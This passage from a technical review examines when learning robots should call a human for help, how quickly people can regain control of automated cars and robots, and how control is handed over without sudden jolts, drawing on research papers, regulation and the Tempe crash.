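An ensemble's variance rises in unfamiliar situations, whether or not the robot is about to make a mistake. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The car needed help when the vehicle in front turned sharply, but the variance stayed low. Later in training, the variance triggered a call for help on a curve that the car could already handle.

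Their method, AIM, learns a score for predicted disagreement instead. For situations in which the expert had control, training gives the expert's action a target score of −1. If the policy's current action in the same situation differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance, that action gets a target of +1. As the policy learns to match the expert, fewer actions get the +1 target and the scores fall. A second training term passes scores back to earlier steps, so the monitor can request help before the mistake happens. Without this term, the trained policy's success rate in the driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

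AIM asks for human help when the current situation's score would rank in the top 5% of scores for situations the policy has visited. The program recalculates this threshold during training, so 5% of the recorded situations always score above it, however good the policy becomes. The number of requests can fall only if new situations score lower than the recorded ones.

With a budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM reached 82%, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert controlled the car for 24% of the steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM did better because of when it called the expert, not because it called less. In a small grid world, AIM also needed less expert help, reaching 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

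These experiments involved no people and used a trained program as the expert. In the two warm-up runs, the program took over whenever its action differed enough from the policy's, so AIM learned the kind of rule its simulated expert followed. The operators in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study responded more to progress than to single actions, so AIM may predict human takeovers less well than the program's.

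### TubeDAgger

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, adapt a method that engineers use to verify control systems. Before training, a program runs the expert from many starting points and encloses the states it reaches at each moment in an ellipsoid. The series of ellipsoids forms a "reach-tube" through time. At time t, the monitor computes how far the robot's state s has strayed from the centre c:

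d = ‖Aₜ(sₜ − cₜ)‖ / rₜ

Aₜ reshapes the ellipsoid into a ball of radius rₜ, so d is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. The monitor might call for help when d reaches 0.8, for example.

The tube comes with a statistical guarantee, at 80% confidence in these experiments. The guarantee covers only where the expert goes, so a state outside the tube may still be safe. The monitor also has to compare the robot's state with the right moment of the task. A packing arm that pauses for two seconds over a tangled chain would fall behind its tube and might trigger a call for help even if it didn't need any.

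Lemmel and colleagues tested the method on simulated balancing and walking tasks, again with programs as experts. On a simulated running figure called halfcheetah, TubeDAgger needed 84 switches of control before the policy could run without the expert, compared with 536 for LazyDAgger and 109 for an ensemble method. The paper's appendix gives different counts for the same tasks, but TubeDAgger has or ties for the fewest switches in both sets.

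The TubeDAgger paper also claims that reward stayed the same, but its figures do not fully support this. TubeDAgger's policies scored 9,135 on halfcheetah, against 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for the ensemble. They were also slightly worse on a four-legged walker, but better on a double pendulum. These results use the best limits from a search over several settings. With less suitable limits, one version of TubeDAgger dropped from 7,338 to 4,365 on halfcheetah, so the method still needs tuning.

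### Reward-DAgger

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a signal closer to the one that real operators seemed to respond to. A pretrained reward model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the camera images and the instruction. Because the model does not use the policy's internal workings, it does not need recalibrating each time the policy changes.

The robot asks for help if the last 75 estimates fall almost steadily and by at least 0.05, as they would after a dropped object. It also asks if the last 225 show no upward trend, as they would after repeated failed grasps. Both tests measure the trend by rank correlation, which is +1 when every estimate is higher than the one before and −1 when every estimate is lower. The first test also requires a minimum drop because rank correlation ignores the size of changes. A fall from 0.620 to 0.616 in equal steps has a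 correlation of −1 but is too small to suggest a problem.

Li and colleagues chose these settings on four simulated tasks and used them unchanged on a real arm. The policy was a pretrained VLA, and a person finished the run whenever a monitor signalled for help. The table gives success without help before training and after two rounds of training. Each figure comes from 20 rollouts. Diff-DAgger, the third method, measures uncertainty by how poorly the policy removes noise from its own proposed movement.

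| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger tied with Diff-DAgger on the marker, after trailing it in the first round (30% to 35%), and finished behind ThriftyDAgger on the bread. Each gap is a single rollout, as are several of the gaps in Reward-DAgger's favour during training. In simulation, Reward-DAgger had the highest final success on two of four tasks. Diff-DAgger beat it in three of the 12 real-robot comparisons of return on human effort, which weighs success against how often the person has to step in. The more consistent result is that Reward-DAgger improved in every round on all four real tasks, which neither of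 the other methods did.

The settings transferred well only when the researchers chose them on several tasks. Settings chosen on a single task lost accuracy on others, while those chosen on three tasks kept their average accuracy on a fourth, although calls came about 7% later. One of these three-task sets still lost 11 percentage points on a further task. The monitor also reacts late by design. Li and colleagues acknowledge that failed grasps may continue for several seconds before a call, so the method is unsuitable where a mistake is dangerous or hard to undo.

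### Setting a limit from successful runs

Many monitors take their limit from runs that went well. The engineer records N successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. If the engineer will accept false alarms in a share α of successful runs, the limit is the maximum in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is a form of conformal prediction. The calibration in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs and an α of 0.05, so k = 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the limit is the highest of the 19 maxima. A twentieth successful run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all the others, which gives the 5%. With only ten runs, k would be 11 and no recorded score could serve as the limit.

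The guarantee bounds only the chance of wrongly flagging a successful run, as the proof in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes explicit. It doesn't bound the chance of missing a failure, so a monitor that never calls for help would satisfy it. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs an engineer might have recorded. For about one set in seven, more than 10% of later successful runs will exceed the limit.

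The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. A different lamp or box can break this assumption, and so can retraining the policy, which happens often while a robot is learning. In simulation, Li and colleagues had to collect 50 new runs after every update to recalibrate or retrain three rival monitors. They left these monitors out of the real-robot tests because calibration on 20 runs was too unstable.

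ThriftyDAgger and AIM also use quantiles, but they compute them over individual steps from all kinds of runs. Their limits control how often the robot calls for help but don't guarantee a bound on how many of those calls are mistaken.

Reported detection rates also need careful reading, because studies count detections differently. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a failed run counts as detected if the monitor warns at any point, which could be before anything has gone wrong. The surgical study counts a detection only if the score is above the limit at or after the start of the failure. Detection times can mislead too, since *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor that flags every run immediately will have an excellent detection time but no practical use.

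### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 5% per run is very different from 5% per check. Suppose a monitor checks the packing arm five times a second during a 60-second run in which nothing goes wrong. It makes 300 checks, and at 5% per check it produces

300 × 0.05 = 15 false alarms

on average. If the checks were independent, only about one run in five million would pass without any.

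Calling only after two alarms in a row barely reduces the number of calls if false alarms tend to persist from one check to the next, and it delays every genuine call by a fifth of a second. If the checks were independent, the chance of two false alarms in any given pair would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the 299 pairs would give about 0.75 false alarms per run. But images taken a fifth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a misleading shadow that raises one score will probably raise the next. Suppose that after a false alarm the next check is also false 80% of the time. The 15 false alarms then come in about three bursts of five, and about 2.4 of those bursts last at least two checks and still trigger a call.

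*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) measured how many calls for help were unnecessary. Its monitor watches π0.5, a pretrained VLA, and calls GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, instead of a person. It calls when four of the last five scores exceed a limit or when one score crosses a separate "hard" limit. The monitor called Astra in 61 of 200 simulated runs. Astra returned control without acting in 48 of those runs, and π0.5 completed all 48.

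The researchers also took 59 of the situations that had prompted a first call for help and restarted the policy from each one five times, without help. It succeeded in 77.6% of these trials. On the easiest group of tasks it succeeded in 95.8%, so most of the calls on those tasks were unnecessary. However, the restarts may not reproduce the original runs exactly. On one task the policy succeeded in only 3 of 25 restarts, although all five original runs had succeeded without any action from Astra.

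As the policy improves, a larger share of the robot's calls for help are needless. A monitor might catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of successful runs. If the policy fails in 10 of 100 runs, the monitor makes 9 justified calls and 4.5 needless ones. If the policy fails in only one run, it makes 0.9 justified calls and about 5 needless ones. When about five calls in six are needless, an operator may well stop hurrying to answer them.

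### Handovers planned in advance

Designers who know which steps tend to fail can schedule the person's help for those steps, without judging how the current run is going. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm intended to help people with motor impairments. Song, Fu and colleagues observed that pretrained VLAs usually interpret the task correctly and reach for the right object, but often fail at the moment of contact. In their system, the VLA makes the large movements and the user is brought in for each grasp and release.

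Assistron requests help only when a small network predicts from wrist-camera images that a grasp or release is near and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper. The second condition prevents requests when the arm is only passing close to an object. Song and colleagues trained the network on automatically labelled frames, counting the two seconds before each gripper movement as positive. The network classified 81.2% of test frames correctly.

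When both conditions hold, the system suspends the VLA's gripper command and alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. The user then shares control with the VLA, using the joystick to steer the movement that the VLA generates. After the grasp or release, the VLA continues alone. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

Seventeen novices used the arm to tidy a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the steps with Assistron, 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% when they could only give the VLA spoken instructions. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds against 306), and users reported less mental and physical effort but also less trust. With Assistron, they were busy for 56.5% of the time, including 14.8% spent speaking, so it reduces the user's effort but doesn't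 free them for other work. All the participants were able-bodied, and the benefit might be larger or smaller for people with motor impairments.

A planned handover cannot help when the robot fails at a step where no handover was planned. In one run, the VLA stayed at the drawer after the user had asked for a grape, and the user had to pull the arm away. Such interventions also count towards the 91.3%, and the study did not test a version in which users decided every takeover themselves. The results therefore show that people and the VLA worked well together, but not how much the planned handovers contributed.

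For the packing arm, a planned handover at the flaps would make sense if most attempts failed there. The operator would sometimes help with a flap that the policy could have tucked in alone, but the arm could give half a minute's warning, whereas an alarm triggered by a failure leaves no time to prepare.

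## How long a person needs to regain control

An alarm helps only if the operator can act before the harm occurs. Most of the evidence on how long people need comes from cars. Engineers classify these by how much attention they require from the driver, using a scale from the engineering body SAE. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road throughout. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film on certain roads but has to take over when the car signals.

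### From the alarm to steady control

Suppose a Level 3 car approaches a closed lane and issues a takeover request while its driver is watching a video. The driver has to notice the request, look up, work out what is wrong and where the other cars are, choose between braking and changing lanes, and press the pedal or turn the wheel. Then the driver has to steady the car, which may be swerving or braking too hard. These steps overlap. For example, a driver can grab the wheel before understanding why the car issued the request.

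The takeover time runs from the request until the person is controlling the car. The time budget runs from the request until the car reaches the hazard or stops coping. The difference between them is the buffer:

buffer = time budget − takeover time

With a budget of seven seconds and a takeover time of three, the driver has four seconds left to get around the closed lane.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others count it from the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a pedal movement of more than 10% of its range. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, measured both in a simulator. Thirty people watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h, and each took over in 18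 situations. They took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button for manual driving and another 3.89 seconds to make a deliberate input, so timing only the button press would have captured less than half the total. The longest delay between the button press and a deliberate input was 21.20 seconds.

Fog, the distance to the car in front and that car's braking had little effect on when people pressed the button. But the second interval averaged 5.29 seconds when the car in front kept its speed and 2.73 seconds when it braked hard. Drivers probably chose some of this delay, because a driver with a clear road ahead has no reason to brake or steer.

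A person can make a deliberate input before regaining good control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation gave them control.

### What lengthens a takeover

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on driver takeovers. The widest range of takeover times it reports comes from the earlier review of 129 experiments that de Winter and colleagues cite. The 520 average times in that earlier review run from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Each is a group average, so individual drivers' times vary even more.

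Records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers give a shorter mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

The review lists 23 influences on takeover time. In one experiment, dense traffic raised the average for younger drivers from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones in that experiment, but in another, where everyone was reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Adding sound and vibration to a visual request cut the response time of drivers on the phone from 2.56 to 2.22 seconds. The experiments differ in too many ways to rank these influences.

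The time budget affects the takeover time. In one experiment, drivers took over in 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds when given budgets of 5, 8 and 10 seconds. People who have more time tend to use some of it to look around, so a fast takeover may be hasty. But doubling the budget from 5 to 10 seconds added only 0.55 seconds to the takeover, so drivers had 4.45 more seconds left afterward. In another experiment, drivers responded slightly faster with the longer budget.

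### Designing for slow drivers

Many drivers take over in close to the average time, but a few are far slower. A time limit set at the average would be too short for a large share of drivers. The younger readers, for example, averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which is common for data with a few very slow times, 41% of them would need longer than the average.

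The driver also needs time after the first input. One study in the review found that four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below its chosen limit. The table combines that buffer with the log-normal curve.

| Time budget | Drivers with no deliberate input before it ends | Drivers with less than four seconds of buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 5% | 56% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 9% |
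| 15 seconds | 0.05% | 0.5% |

These figures are only illustrative. The readers were under no urgent threat, so they would probably have reacted faster with a seven-second budget. Still, the table shows why a few very slow responses can matter more than a small rise in the average. Out of a million requests, 0.8% is 8,000 cases in which the driver has done nothing after ten seconds.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

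UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads, calls a takeover request a "transition demand". After issuing the demand, the car must keep driving and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car may begin this manoeuvre sooner if it has a severe fault. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the car must also switch off any film or game on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the demand, and the driver can override the system at any time.

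If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without relying on the driver. The car must also check throughout the journey that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, for instance by monitoring eye closure and head movement.

A car travels 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it holds its speed for those ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the manoeuvre, it needs another 35 metres at the lower speed and 163 metres at the higher one. At 130 km/h it has to issue the demand about 524 metres before the point where it must stop. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but a camera may not detect an object on the road at that distance, so the car must be able to deal with such objects without the driver.

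The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum amended about 90 existing regulations to clarify how they apply to fully automated vehicles, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It also adopted the first global rules for such vehicles, which are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

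Few drivers now benefit from the ten seconds. Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz receives world’s first internationally valid system approval for Level 3 conditionally* (2021) reported that Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021 for Drive Pilot, which at first worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The company later raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW introduced a similar option in 2024. Both companies decided to drop these systems from their updated 2026 models, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited benefit to customers and weak demand. A Czech article from November 2026, Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz získal v Německu povolení pro asistenta, který zvládá celou trasu*, still describes Drive Pilot as available,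 so Mercedes may not have withdrawn it everywhere. A Mercedes spokesperson quoted in Jacobs' *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* expected a more useful system within two or three years.

Mercedes has turned to a Level 2 system that also works in cities. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that German authorities approved it in November 2026 under a different rule, UN Regulation 171. Under that rule, the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road and be ready to act at once, without the ten seconds' notice.

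### Half a second of warning

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track. Neither car issued a takeover request, so the researchers treated lane-departure warnings as requests. In bends taken too fast for the software, one car gave its warning an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. The warning also switched off the lane-keeping system, just as the car was about to leave the lane.

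The researchers compare these times with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, the second car covered about 16 metres between the warning and the edge of the lane. A driver who took 2.72 seconds would have travelled 91 metres before making an input, 75 metres past the point where the car left the lane.

The test was severe, because holding a bend with a radius of 250 metres at 120 km/h takes a sideways acceleration of nearly half that of gravity. An attentive driver would also probably react in less than 2.72 seconds, or slow down before the bend without any warning. The reported warning times are all under a second, but they are not entirely consistent. The paper reports that the first car gave its warnings 0.48 to 0.79 seconds before departure in three tests, but three values with those extremes cannot average 0.56.

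The paper's proposed minimum times deserve more caution. For obstacles ahead, it adds the 2.72-second average to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when its test drivers took over from a car that had missed the obstacle. This gives 4.12 seconds. But the drivers were told to wait until a collision was no more than two seconds away, so the 1.40 seconds partly reflects the test procedure. For bends, the paper adds the same 1.40 seconds to the 0.47 seconds of warning and gets 1.87 seconds. This sum makes little sense as a measure of what a driver needs, because a car that gave less warning would produce a lower minimum.

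When a car does not detect that it is failing, the driver has to notice the danger without a warning. On a straight road at 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and neither gave a warning. In one of the two real crashes that inspired the tests, a car entered a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before the collision, with no alert. The driver braked and steered only in the last 0.75 seconds, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. In the other crash, the driver took over 1.49 seconds before hitting an engineering vehicle in a construction zone, also with no warning.

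### Why watching makes people less ready

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes unusual skill because something has already gone wrong, but operators lose that skill when the machine does the everyday work. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that industrial plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

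Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. If a slow leak in a tyre makes the car pull to one side, lane-keeping software may steer against the pull until it reaches its limit. A driver steering by hand would feel the pull early, but one who is only watching sees the car drive straight until it starts to leave its lane.

It is hard to watch attentively for long. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A good policy creates the same conditions, because an operator who sees one failure a week has little to hold their attention. Liang and colleagues' review distinguishes the resulting fatigue from sleepiness, since a bored driver can be slow to regain control while wide awake.

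Experimenters call the loss of understanding the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of a computer, which then failed. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had noticed the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. The 1999 study of levels of automation found a similar problem with actions. Letting the computer carry them out improved performance while everything worked, but people recovered less well when it failed.

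These experiments suggest that a camera cannot confirm that a driver is ready just by showing that their eyes are on the road. They also suggest that having the driver do some manual work helps, although this makes automation less attractive.

### The Tempe crash

An Uber test car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

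| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| The next four seconds | The classification changes repeatedly, and the software never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
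| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. When the alarm did sound, she had a time budget of 0.2 seconds, far too little for anyone to regain control.

An attentive operator would not have needed the alarm. The board concluded that if the operator had been attentive, she would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

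It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings and had no system to alert her when she looked away. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

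The operator's inattention and the company's design both help explain the crash, because Uber relied mainly on one person's unbroken attention for safety in a job that made such attention difficult. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, put a second person back in the cars, began monitoring operators live and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Monitoring, staged warnings and longer budgets

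Driver monitoring addresses the most obvious part of the problem. A car can warn a driver who looks away too long, or refuse to continue in automated mode. In their review, Liang and colleagues consider sensors in the wheel and pedals well tested, but these mainly detect whether the driver is physically ready. They describe cameras that track the driver's gaze as promising, although poor light or an obstructed view can stop them from working. Devices that measure heart rate may reveal fatigue, but movement disturbs their readings.

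Staged warnings give the driver time to understand the scene before acting. The first is a signal to get ready, and the second is a request to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers did best with seven seconds between the two. With nine seconds, they turned more of their attention back to their other task. But older people in another experiment preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15, so the best length depends on the driver and on whether researchers measure comfort or speed.

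An adaptive time budget would give each driver a different amount of notice. To develop one, Liang and colleagues put 57 people in a simulated car at 100 km/h. Each took over nine times to avoid an obstacle, in different traffic and after memory tasks of varying difficulty. The budget was always seven seconds. No one crashed, but most drivers wanted more time. Braking, steering and satisfaction were best when drivers had five to six seconds of buffer. The researchers propose this rule, where T is the predicted takeover time:

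time budget = T + 6.35 seconds if T is at most 3 seconds, and T + 5.30 seconds otherwise

A driver expected to take two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to take five would get 10.30. Because of the jump in the rule near three seconds, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, oddly gets only 8.40.

The evidence for the rule is also indirect, because no one in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget. The budget was fixed at seven seconds, so a six-second buffer meant that the driver had reacted within about one second. Such drivers may have braked more gently because they were more skilled or the traffic was lighter, rather than because of the buffer. The rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than the seven-second budget did, with a 13% lower average error. But most drivers had asked for more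 than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine seconds might have matched their preferences equally well.

Adaptive time budgets also depend on the car knowing early that it will need the driver. It can ask a tired driver to take over sooner before a motorway exit, but it cannot give ten seconds' notice of another car cutting in. In such cases the machine has to act alone. Kashikar reports in *Mercedes-Benz gets official authorisation for conditionally Level 3 automated driving* that if the driver never responded to Drive Pilot, the car stopped, turned on its hazard lights, called for help and unlocked its doors. A stationary car on a motorway is still in danger, but stopping gives even the slowest driver a chance to respond. An automatic stop cannot help with failures the car does not detect.

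### From cars to robot arms

Taking over a packing arm involves much the same steps as taking over a car, and the arm's operator can become bored or lose track of the task just as a driver can. Takeover times measured in cars are less useful for estimating how long the operator needs. Most drivers have used a steering wheel for years and start with the road in front of them. An operator called away from other work may have to find the controller, match a hand to the gripper's position and work out which box flap is still open. A remote operator also has to cope with network delay.

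When the arm can stop and wait, a slow operator only delays the task, so the slowest response times matter much less. Stopping doesn't help when a glass is already slipping from the gripper, or when the arm is pressing on a person. For those parts of a task, designers need to know how long their own operators take to regain control, including the slowest.

The robot-learning experiments described earlier mostly report success rates and the number or length of interventions, with little information on how quickly an operator responds to a call. Hoque and colleagues include the time lost in switching in their formula for the operator's burden, but a single figure for that time does not separate picking up the controller from making a useful movement. A better log would record when the alarm sounds, when the operator first touches the controller, when they make their first deliberate movement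 and when the task starts to progress again. The distinction matters for the 1.5-second preview in the PHIL headset, which can be enough for someone already watching with a finger on the trigger, but probably not for someone who has just looked up from another job.

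## Passing control to the person without a jolt

A takeover can go wrong in its first instant even when the operator responds in time. While the policy runs, the operator's hand is usually in a different place and posture from the robot's. If the software starts sending the hand's position to the robot at the takeover, the robot moves abruptly to match it. A packing arm holding a loop of chain might swing 20 centimetres sideways and drop the chain.

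The problem is worse for robot hands with many joints. *Hand-in-the-Loop*, the system with a full takeover mode and a copilot mode, calls the sudden change a "gesture jump". If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand hangs open, an abrupt switch opens the robot's fingers, and the drill falls.

Force can jump as well as position. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compliant Residual DAgger* that when a robot is pressing on something, a person who takes over rarely matches its force at once. The recording then contains movements the operator never intended, and a policy trained on it may copy them.

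### Controls that follow the robot

If the operator's controls move with the robot, they are already in the right position at the takeover. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot with a pair of "leader" arms for the operator, jointed much like the robot's own. While the policy runs, motors keep the leader arms in the same posture as the robot. At the takeover, the robot starts following the leader arms instead. AutoIntervene also has a leader-follower set-up.

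During the intervention, the motors on each side pull the two arms together. Leaving out similar terms for differences in speed, the torques at each joint are

robot: K(θ_L − θ_R)  and  leader: cK(θ_R − θ_L)

where θ_L and θ_R are the joint angles of the leader and the robot, K is the stiffness and c is a number below 1 that reduces what the operator feels. Suppose K is 20 newton-metres per radian, c is 0.2 and the robot lags by 0.1 radians because it is pressing on a box. The robot's motor pushes with 2 newton-metres, and the operator feels a resistance of 0.4. Wu and colleagues make the leader arms stiff while the policy runs, so that they track the robot closely, and softer during an intervention, so that they are easy to move.

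On a task that involved driving to a bin and placing a metal beam in it, a policy trained with this system succeeded 91.7% of the time after 20 recordings that included interventions, compared with 58.3% after 20 full demonstrations. But Wu and colleagues did not test takeovers with the controller out of position, so it is unclear from this result how much the alignment helped. The system also needs many custom parts, and play in the gears may limit fine work. A motorised control strapped to the operator's body would be risky, because it would move the operator whenever the policy moved the robot.

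### Sending only the change

Relative control works with an ordinary controller, because the software sends only the movement made since the takeover:

robot's target = robot's position at takeover + (hand's position now − hand's position at takeover)

At takeover the bracketed term is zero, so the robot stays where it is. If the operator's hand then moves three centimetres to the left, so does the gripper. Gu and colleagues' chain-packing system controls its arms this way.

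Relative control is harder to use for fingers. Suppose the robot holds a block with its thumb and fingertip 3 centimetres apart, while the operator's are 8 centimetres apart. Relative control keeps the robot's grip at 3 centimetres until the operator moves, but the 5-centimetre difference between the two hands remains. If the robot's hand is open wider than the operator's at the takeover, the operator's fingers can touch while the robot's are still apart.

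*Hand-in-the-Loop* deals with this by matching changes at the fingertips instead of at the joints. Let v be the line from the wrist to a fingertip and t₀ the moment of takeover. At every step, the software looks for robot joint angles that make

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)

for all five fingers, after scaling the operator's hand to the robot's. As the operator begins to pinch, the software gives more weight to the gap between thumb and fingertip and shrinks its target towards zero, so that the robot's pinch closes too. Further terms discourage collisions between fingers and sudden joint movements.

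The researchers tested this on a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands. The operator wore sensor gloves and pressed a foot pedal to take over. In the first experiment, the robot held a drill or a bread clip while the operator took over three times in each of ten trials. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. With the new method, the robot kept its grip nearly every time. The mean jump in the joint commands fell from 0.0438 to 0.000068 on the bread clip, a reduction of 99.8%, and from 0.0275 to 0.000265 on the drill.

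A second experiment examined what operators could do after taking control. Two operators each made five attempts at picking up and placing small parts, and five at picking up a drill and pressing its trigger. The table combines the results of both experiments. "Relative joint commands" is a simpler method that adds the change in the ordinary teleoperation command to the robot's joint angles at the takeover.

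| Method | Jump at takeover, bread clip | Mean time to place parts | Failed grasps in ten trials | Drill successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teleoperation | 0.0438 | 52.9 s | 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Relative joint commands | 0.00623 | 56.7 s | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| *Hand-in-the-Loop* | 0.000068 | 42.8 s | 1 | 8 of 10 |

The simpler method removes 86% of the jump, but operators using it failed to grasp parts about as often as with ordinary teleoperation. Matching the fingertips therefore seems to matter more for grasping after the takeover than for reducing the jump. The jump cannot explain the difference in grasping, because operators in this experiment had control from the start. The paper attributes the better grasps mainly to finger posture, but it also credits ordinary teleoperation with good posture, so the reason is not entirely clear.

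These results are tentative because there were only two operators and ten trials per condition. Most of the time saved came from one operator, whose average fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds, while the other's fell from 43.9 to 40.0. The two missed drill successes could be due to chance, but the paper plausibly suggests that they occurred because the robot's fingers respond slightly differently than in ordinary teleoperation and the operators could not feel the trigger.

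### Adding to the policy's movement

In a full takeover, the policy's commands no longer reach the robot. Residual control keeps them and adds the operator's movement on top. In the copilot mode of *Hand-in-the-Loop*, the software measures how fast the operator's wrist is moving and shifts the arm's target accordingly:

arm's target = policy's target + gain × wrist velocity × length of the time step

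The robot does not jump when the operator takes over, because a wrist at rest adds nothing to the robot's motion. When the wrist stops, the added motion fades, so the operator doesn't have to return to a neutral position. A correction therefore lasts only if the policy continues from the arm's new position instead of steering back to its old path.

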